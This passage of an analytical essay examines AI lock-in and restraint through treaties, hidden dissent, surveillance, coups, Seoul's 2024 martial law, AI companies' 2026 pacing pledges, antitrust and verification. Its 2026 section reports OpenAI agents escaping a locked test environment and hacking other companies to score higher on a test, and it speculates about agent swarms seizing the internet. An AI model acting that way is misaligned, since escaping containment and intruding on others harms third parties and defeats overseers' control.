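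The amount of power at stake is a more serious limitation. The victims of breaches of the two 1972 treaties could survive them because they kept their nuclear weapons and had years to decide what to do. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious point of this kind. A country with enough warheads to deter an attack can tolerate a rival with somewhat more. If each advance in AI brought more power, parties to an agreement would have less reason to accept parity and could not safely ignore a small breach.

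## Evidence from regimes: hidden opposition, surveillance and failed power grabs

Treaties restrain a ruler only from outside the country, so restraint from within depends on subjects, soldiers and officials. Models of how these people coordinate assume that many of them hide what they think and watch what others do. Researchers have tested parts of this account in Russia, China and Hong Kong. South Korea's six hours of martial law in December 2024 left an unusually full record of who refused orders and when.

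### Counting people who won't say what they think

People in a dictatorship may answer falsely when a pollster asks whether they support the leader. A list experiment lets them reveal a view without stating it. The pollster randomly splits a sample into two groups. One group sees three names and the other sees the same three plus the leader's, and each person says only how many of the people listed they support. Because the split is random, a difference between the groups' average answers should come from the added name.

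*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015. In one version, the three names were the leaders of parties that the Kremlin tolerated. People who saw only those names supported 1.11 of them on average, while people who also saw Vladimir Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. With about 1,600 people in the survey, the true figure could have been from 70% to 91%, so the gap is little evidence that people lied when asked directly.

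The method has two known biases, which work in opposite directions. One is that someone who supports nobody on the list may say "one", because answering "none" reveals that he doesn't support Putin. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo by the same researchers, gives a worst case for this bias. If everyone who claimed to support exactly one person on the longer list really supported nobody, Putin's support would have been only 44% to 47%. But many of those people probably did support Putin and none of the others.

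The other bias is artificial deflation, in which people tend to undercount when a list is longer. If a fourth name makes one person in ten overlook somebody they support, the estimate falls by ten points even though nobody has lied. To check for this, the researchers ran a list experiment on Fidel Castro, since Russians have no obvious reason to lie about him. His support was 60% when they asked directly and 51% in the list experiment, a gap as large as any they found for Putin.

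This check became crucial when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). In 2020 and 2021, the list estimates of Putin's support were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. The list estimates for other politicians were also below the direct answers, so the gap is not clear evidence of growing fear.

| Politician (2021) | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
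|---|---|---|
| Putin, March | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Castro, March | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, the former Soviet leader, June | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist candidate, June | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, March | 22% | 23% |

If the gap for Putin measured fear, the similar gap for Castro would mean that Russians were about as afraid of criticising Castro. Frye and colleagues think it more likely that deflation lowered all these estimates and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some hidden opposition. Deflation should have lowered Navalny's list estimate too, so his figures suggest that he had more supporters than would admit it.

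Results from China point to more concealment. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiments put the figure between 65% and 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86% when people were asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiments. Among people who said they wouldn't protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason when asked directly, whereas the list experiments implied that fear kept nearly 40% of respondents from protesting. On average, people overstated their support for the regime by more than 25 percentage points, about twice the average Graeme Blair and colleagues (2020) found when they pooled earlier list experiments on support for authoritarian regimes.

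Deflation might explain much of the drop in support, since Castro's measured support fell by 22 points in Russia, but it can't explain why the estimate of fear rose. Careless answers could explain both, because people who answer at random pull every estimate towards 50%, but the results hardly changed when the researchers left out inattentive respondents. True support may be even lower, because people who suspect that the state monitors online surveys may not trust a list to protect them. The Chinese surveys are therefore better evidence that fear is common than for any particular percentage.

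Even with an exact percentage, we wouldn't know how close a regime is to a revolt. In Kuran's model, that depends on how many others each person needs to see protesting before joining, and a list experiment measures only how many people conceal their views. Believing that a regime is popular may also lead some people to support it sincerely, while others only pretend to out of fear. In a series of Russian surveys, Noah Buckley and colleagues found that information about Putin's popularity changed people's own support for him, and list experiments suggested that the change was sincere.

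### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In threshold models, people become more willing to protest when they expect others to. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong, where opponents of Beijing's rule used to march every year on 1 July.

A week before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, researchers asked students at a university there whether they planned to go. They also asked the students to guess how many others in the study planned to go, paying a small amount for an accurate guess. About 17% of the students planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Of the students who were told, those who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout, and those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked the students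 whether they had gone.

| Student's original guess | Marched, if not told the true figure | Marched, if told |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more students planned to march than they had expected became less likely to march themselves, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely. The second effect is statistically much stronger. Both results rely on students' own reports and on small numbers, since only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. The researchers had also run list experiments on the same group, which suggested that the students were honest about views that were sensitive but legal. About 47% openly supported independence for Hong Kong, and the list estimate was similar. But support for political violence rose from 22% when students were asked directly to 39% when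 the list hid their individual answers.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. A student who expects the crowd to be large enough to impress the government without them can free ride. Students also believed that the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. Finally, marching in a small crowd gives one's friends a stronger signal of commitment. The evidence for each reason is only suggestive.

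The second reason explains how this result and the threshold model could both be right. Suppose the police break up 5% of marches of 10,000 people and 40% of marches of 100,000, and that a crackdown injures 10% of the smaller crowd or 2% of the larger one. A marcher's risk of injury is then 0.5% in the small march and 0.8% in the large one. If the police instead attack every march, the risks are 10% and 2%, so the large march is much safer. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect the threshold pattern where protest is illegal, or where a single uprising will either bring down the ruler or fail for good. They expect free riding in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some dissent.

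The combination would be bad for people trying to stop a gradual takeover. They may stay at home while protesting is fairly safe because they expect others to go, like Hume's thousand neighbours, and then stay at home once it becomes dangerous because they expect nobody else to go. In Hong Kong the safer period ended in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities have allowed no 1 July march since.

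In a later experiment at the same university, researchers offered some students a paid task at the 2017 march. Those students were more likely to march again the next year, but only if enough of their classmates had received the same offer. An opposition group might therefore do better to recruit friends together than to announce a large expected turnout.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

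In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between facial recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. They combined these with records of 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports.

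Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. The places with the most AI would therefore often be the most restless even if the AI worked, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which the police can't control. Unrest is more likely in some kinds of weather, particularly when people are protesting elsewhere in China. If facial recognition works, the same conditions should lead to fewer incidents in places that had already bought more of it.

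An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in past purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents brought six. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the two together cut the effect by at least half, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

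AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect. This counts against the possibility that well-run places just have more technology and less unrest. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This is modest but direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep control.

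The evidence isn't conclusive. Police departments chose how much AI to buy, and unmeasured differences between them might explain part of the result. The main estimate is barely statistically significant. About three quarters of the incidents were demands or threats rather than protests, although the pattern was similar for protests alone. It's also unclear from the study whether the police arrested likely protesters in advance or people stayed at home because they expected to be identified.

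Unrest also helped the companies that supplied the police. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released almost 50% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Unrest can therefore lead to better technology, which makes later unrest easier to suppress. MacAskill imagined a similar process, in which rulers use one period of security to obtain the next. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

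Such tools may also change how a government rules. Xu Xu (2021) studied an earlier Chinese programme of digital surveillance and found that local governments with access to it spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. A government that can identify its opponents may have less reason to win everyone else's support. In later work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years when they faced unrest.

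Surveillance has not made sudden revolts impossible. In November 2022 a fire in the Chinese city of Ürümqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for delaying their escape. Crowds gathered in many cities holding blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Being in a crowd gave protesters some protection at the time, but much less afterwards, when police traced and detained some of them, apparently in some cases through phone records and cameras.

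### What officers believe about one another

An army can keep a ruler in power after he has lost the public, or remove him when nobody is protesting. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed or fail mainly because of what officers believe about one another. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to join whichever side he expects the others to join. Plotters therefore try to appear to have already won, which is why they so often seize the radio station, even when it has no other military value.

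Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coup attempts and collected data on 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Attempts led from the top of the armed forces succeeded about two thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about two fifths, and those from the lower ranks less than a third. He argues that generals have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders that shape what everybody expects.

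They also command more troops, so the success rates alone can't distinguish the effect of beliefs from that of strength. Small plots that nearly worked are better evidence. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men captured the radio station, announced that he had taken power and nearly succeeded against an army many times larger. Singh's interviews are weaker evidence, because officers may find it easier to say they went along to prevent bloodshed than to admit they supported a plot.

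His account implies that a president who wants to seize more power has a great advantage, because soldiers normally expect one another to obey him, but that this advantage could vanish quickly if they began to see one another hesitate.

### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Lawmakers tried to reach their chamber to vote before the soldiers and police Yoon had sent there could stop them.

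The police closed the gates within about 20 minutes. They then let lawmakers through for roughly half an hour, because some officers doubted they had any legal grounds to stop them, and closed the gates again after the decree. Meanwhile, special forces helicopters were waiting for permission to enter the restricted airspace over central Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defence Command withheld it because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flights. This delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and the first ones landed at around 11:48.

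By then thousands of people had come to the Assembly, and some were blocking military vehicles. Lawmakers who couldn't get through the gates, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at about half past midnight, but they did not open fire. Assembly staff held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers.

Several commanders later described orders they had not carried out. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned him, said there were not yet enough lawmakers for a vote, and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Yoon disputed this. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who received a similar order from his own commander, told the troops following him not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said Yoon had told him to help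 with a round-up. Hong also said that when another commander read him a list of politicians to arrest, he stopped writing down the names.

At about 1:01 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, 190 lawmakers, including 18 from his own party, voted to end it. Nobody voted against. The troops began to leave, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him unanimously in April 2025. The court accepted Kwak's account. It also found that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection, ruling that he had sent troops to the Assembly to stop it from functioning. It sentenced him to life in prison, taking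 into account that he had not planned the operation carefully and that most of it had failed. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years.

### Which orders needed human hands

Almost every order that night passed through someone who could slow it down. If the president had controlled automated systems for the gates and flight clearance, the gates could have stayed shut and the helicopters could have been cleared at once. Without the delay in clearance, the special forces would have landed shortly after 11 p.m., when many lawmakers were still on their way. Machines used in place of soldiers in the corridors also might not have stopped for a pile of furniture, and concern about how they looked on television would not have restrained them.

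Whatever kind of soldiers they faced, lawmakers and citizens would still have had to decide for themselves whether to come to the Assembly. But they succeeded partly because the people opposing them held back. The vote had legal force but no physical force, and it ended martial law because commanders, and finally Yoon, accepted it. A president whose troops would obey without persuasion could have ignored it.

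Human soldiers didn't guarantee this outcome. Few people refused openly, and most units went where Yoon's commanders sent them. Many troops had been told little about their mission and could see on their phones that the operation was going badly. Yoon also left the broadcasters on the air, so soldiers, lawmakers and the public saw the same hesitation at once. A better-prepared president might have chosen more loyal units and silenced the media first. In Peru in April 1992, the army obeyed when President Alberto Fujimori ordered it to close Congress, and he stayed in power until 2000.

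The attempts to arrest Yoon a month later are perhaps a clearer example of how obedience can change. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers formed a human wall at his residence and forced investigators to leave. When the investigators returned on 15 January with many more police, most of the guards stood aside, although some of their chiefs still wanted to resist. Yoon's legal position had hardly changed between the two attempts, because the Assembly had suspended him from office before the first. But the guards had had 12 days to consider who was likely to win and whether they would go to prison for helping him, concerns that machines loyal to Yoon would not have had.

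## How AI companies and governments have responded to calls for restraint

In 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow, and the American and Chinese governments set up talks about the risks, but hardly any of this yet limits what anyone may do. Slowing down is a milder request than refusing an order to help lock in a regime with AI. Nobody has yet given soldiers or officials such an order, so there is no record of who would refuse.

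### What the polls ask

Preventing lock-in is a collective action problem only if most parties would prefer to avoid it. Polls provide limited evidence of this because their questions are mostly about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. But it is easy to agree that superintelligence should be safe first, because few people would say they want an unsafe one.

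The wording also doesn't specify who would control the AI. An AI that obeyed one ruler perfectly would be controllable, and MacAskill's scheme for enforcing a constitution needs such an AI. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, comes a little closer to addressing lock-in. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in".

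Some people support a slowdown for reasons other than fear of extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, while about 60% supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. If both figures apply to the same population, at least about 17% supported a pause without being concerned about extinction. Some of them may have been worried about concentrated power, but they could equally have been worried about jobs or fraud.

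A better way to test whether people oppose lock-in would be to ask whether, if AI were safe and obedient, they would accept permanent control of it by one company, by a rival country, or by their own country. Pollsters seem to have rarely, if ever, asked this. Someone who objected only to the first two would oppose lock-in by others but not by their own side, like a bloc in the prisoner's dilemma whose first choice is to entrench itself alone. For now, the premise that most parties oppose lock-in rests mainly on the argument that most of them would lose from it.

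### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

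On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which dropped this pledge. An executive told *Time*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then determine how fast everyone moved and a careful company that had stopped could no longer do useful safety research.

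A player in a stag hunt reasons this way when it expects the others to chase the hare, but so does a player in a prisoner's dilemma, so the change doesn't show which game Anthropic thinks it is in. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised under the new policy to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". A promise to delay only when ahead resembles the behaviour of the careful leader in Roussel and colleagues' model. It offers the least protection when several companies are close together, and in the same model that is when the temptation to race is strongest.

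The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic could rewrite the pledge because it had written it, and nobody outside the company had the power to enforce the original. The old policy did have some influence on others, since GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws can remain in force after a company changes its mind, but they don't include the promise to pause.

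### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds its own successors) that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this with the 2023 open letter that asked every company to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company stopped, since none could be confident the others would follow.

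On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a classic prisoner's dilemma.

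A public list of names can help people who share a view find one another, as in Kuran's model of revolt. But signing this one took less courage than it might seem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development. The signatures show that many staff wanted a way to slow down, but are weak evidence that they would defy an employer who refused to use it.

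Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, days after one of the company's researchers resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Amodei argues that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it is helping to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were then too weak to reveal much about how powerful AI goes wrong, but that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

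His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

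Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

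AI companies and the White House responded to calls for restraint with an agreement much weaker than a limit on the speed of development. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document President Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms amount to pressing ahead and self-policing, with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make its AI more independent.

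### Could the companies legally agree to pause?

The second step of Amodei's plan might break American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts condemn some of these automatically, whatever their benefits, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause would closely resemble such an agreement, because rival companies would be agreeing when not to develop or release their products.

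Even if a court considered the reasons for a pause, it might not accept safety as one. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

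Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, and that others working on similar models should then pause too. The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. A signed commitment is the riskiest, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving would make rivals believe in a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove there was an illegal agreement.

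In the games described earlier, this lowers the value of mutual restraint. Suppose two companies are in a stag hunt where holding back together is worth 3 to each and racing alone is worth 2.5. If a joint pause exposes each to an expected legal cost of 0.6, its value falls to 2.4. Each company then does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

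On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs may not be right, but the suit shows that companies can be sued even for speaking in favour of restraint.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They disagree less than it appears, because a company can decide on its own to let in evaluators or delay a model without much legal risk, whereas agreeing with competitors to limit the pace of development would be riskier. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies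 that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Such a law would also solve the problem of trust among American companies, since each would know that the others faced the same order.

### Who would gain from slowing down?

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring AI developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and would slow frontier progress in general. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

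Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He and Amodei had been arguing about this since at least August, when Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that regulation can help big companies or restrain them, depending on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself (Fortune, 2026).

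The waiting period shows why both could be partly right. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of an American rival when it reaches the threshold. While Anthropic waits 90 days, the rival closes about three months of the gap. But the rival must also wait 90 days when it reaches the threshold, which restores the five-month gap. The rule delays every company without changing their order. A Chinese company outside the law would gain three months on all of them. In his first essay, Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. Officials in Beijing might see the whole package as a plan to slow the race while making sure that America wins it.

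Some critics object to Anthropic's call for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. Karpf shares Amodei's concern about a commercial race to the bottom but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei has denied ever seeking a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes, however, that Amodei has called for a crackdown on companies that copy frontier models by training on their outputs at industrial scale.

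Palihapitiya's complaint matters for lock-in whatever Amodei's motives are. None of the five headings in the November plan mentions concentrated power. The plan is mainly meant to keep people from losing control of AI, and rules written for that purpose could leave a few companies with less competition and closer ties to the government. The law could reduce this danger by letting others act against those companies. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

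Mowshowitz is more critical of Amodei's case for being at the front. Amodei believes a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits a tension, because staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, and that doing so from first place also draws others into the race to superintelligence.

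### Reading statements that are also moves

These statements may not show what executives want, because companies with different motives could make them. A company in a stag hunt would offer to slow down if the others did because it would prefer that outcome. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same offer in the hope that its rivals would slow down first, and a leading company could make it only to keep its lead. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched a new AI company four months later.

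The statements also reach investors and recruits, not only rivals. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, but companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose risks. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would be a mild form of preference falsification.

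Actions that cost something are better evidence, particularly if a company takes them before its rivals do.

| Action in 2026 | Cost if rivals did nothing | Direct effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Little | None |
| OpenAI says it will slow development of its Astra model | A later product | Delays one model |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Outsiders see its methods and failures | None |
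| Six companies sign the White House accord | Little | None |

OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on Astra shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone. But it acted because of concerns about cybersecurity, weeks after its own agents had attacked other companies. A developer whose next accident might lead to lawsuits and anger in Congress may be cautious purely out of self-interest, like the firms in Choi and colleagues' model that pay for the damage their products do.

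If slowing down helped only the leader, the companies that were behind should have objected, but Altman and Musk agreed within hours. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not purely seeking an advantage. Altman and Musk may have shared Amodei's fears. They may also have expected rules that burdened newcomers to benefit their established companies, or judged that agreeing would do them no harm while refusing would look bad. The record fits a stag hunt over losing control of AI at least as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma, though the fit is weak. Embedded evaluators could provide a stronger test. If they confirmed that all the companies were keeping to a common limit they had accepted, a company that still broke it would show that it had never been in a stag hunt.

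Even a successful test would provide little evidence about lock-in, where the harm falls mainly on the losers. No company has yet had to say publicly whether it would give up a chance of lasting control over the economy or the government.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A domestic law would slow only one country. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a more modest agreement, to slow from "extremely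 fast" to "only somewhat fast", might appeal to both governments because it would give up little strategic advantage. He considers even this harder to agree on than joint testing of models, and much harder than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

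A direct line between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A quick call could persuade them otherwise. The line would help with the kind of misunderstanding that Kreps fears in a long and ambiguous race, but it would not restrain a government that understands its rival and wants to get ahead. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their strategic missiles.

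American officials were quick to set limits on the talks with China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That wouldn't rule out limits agreed between two countries, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which created no world authority. But Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China, and a government with that aim has little reason to accept parity.

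Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Like Amodei's appeal, Xi's is partly strategic, since the country that is behind stands to gain if the one ahead slows down.

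The November meeting produced one understanding about conduct. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Each would have trouble checking the other's command systems, and the understanding, as Bessent described it, does not limit how fast either country develops AI or how large a lead it seeks.

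The value of requiring human involvement as a safeguard against domestic lock-in would depend on how many people are involved. On the night of martial law in Seoul, orders had to pass through dozens of people who could delay them. A president who personally directed an army of obedient machines would meet the requirement alone.

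## Technical studies of whether restraint can be verified

The understanding between the United States and China about military AI would be worth more if each government could verify that the other was keeping to it. Researchers think a few years of serious work could make it possible to verify limits on training large AI models. They have given much less attention to verifying that a government or company isn't preparing to entrench itself.

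### How good detection has to be

Suppose two blocs have agreed to hold back, and one of them considers a breakout, meaning a sudden or secret dash ahead. If the other bloc notices in time, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets P, the payoff from a contested race. If it doesn't, the cheat gets T, the payoff from entrenching alone. With a probability *d* of detection in time, cheating is worth *d*P + (1 − *d*)T on average. Holding back is worth R, so restraint pays when

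*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the threshold is one half, so inspectors could miss up to half of all violations and still deter them. The same fraction was the minimum weight on the future in the repeated game, because in both cases the cheat risks ending up in a contested race. The threshold rises with the value of lasting control. If T is 12 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch 90% of violations.

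Detection helps only if it comes within the response window, the time other parties have to respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive. If the window is six months, an inspector who uncovers a secret project after a year is too late.

A detection rate high enough to deter cheating may still be too low to protect the other parties. If a 50% chance of detection is enough for deterrence, a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it overrates its own secrecy, will succeed half the time. The other parties might accept that risk for a violation they could later reverse, but would want a much higher detection rate for lock-in, which they could not.

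### What inspectors could check

Most proposals focus on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, because physical things are easier to check than data or ideas. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a short version of Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). It lists three things governments would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do.

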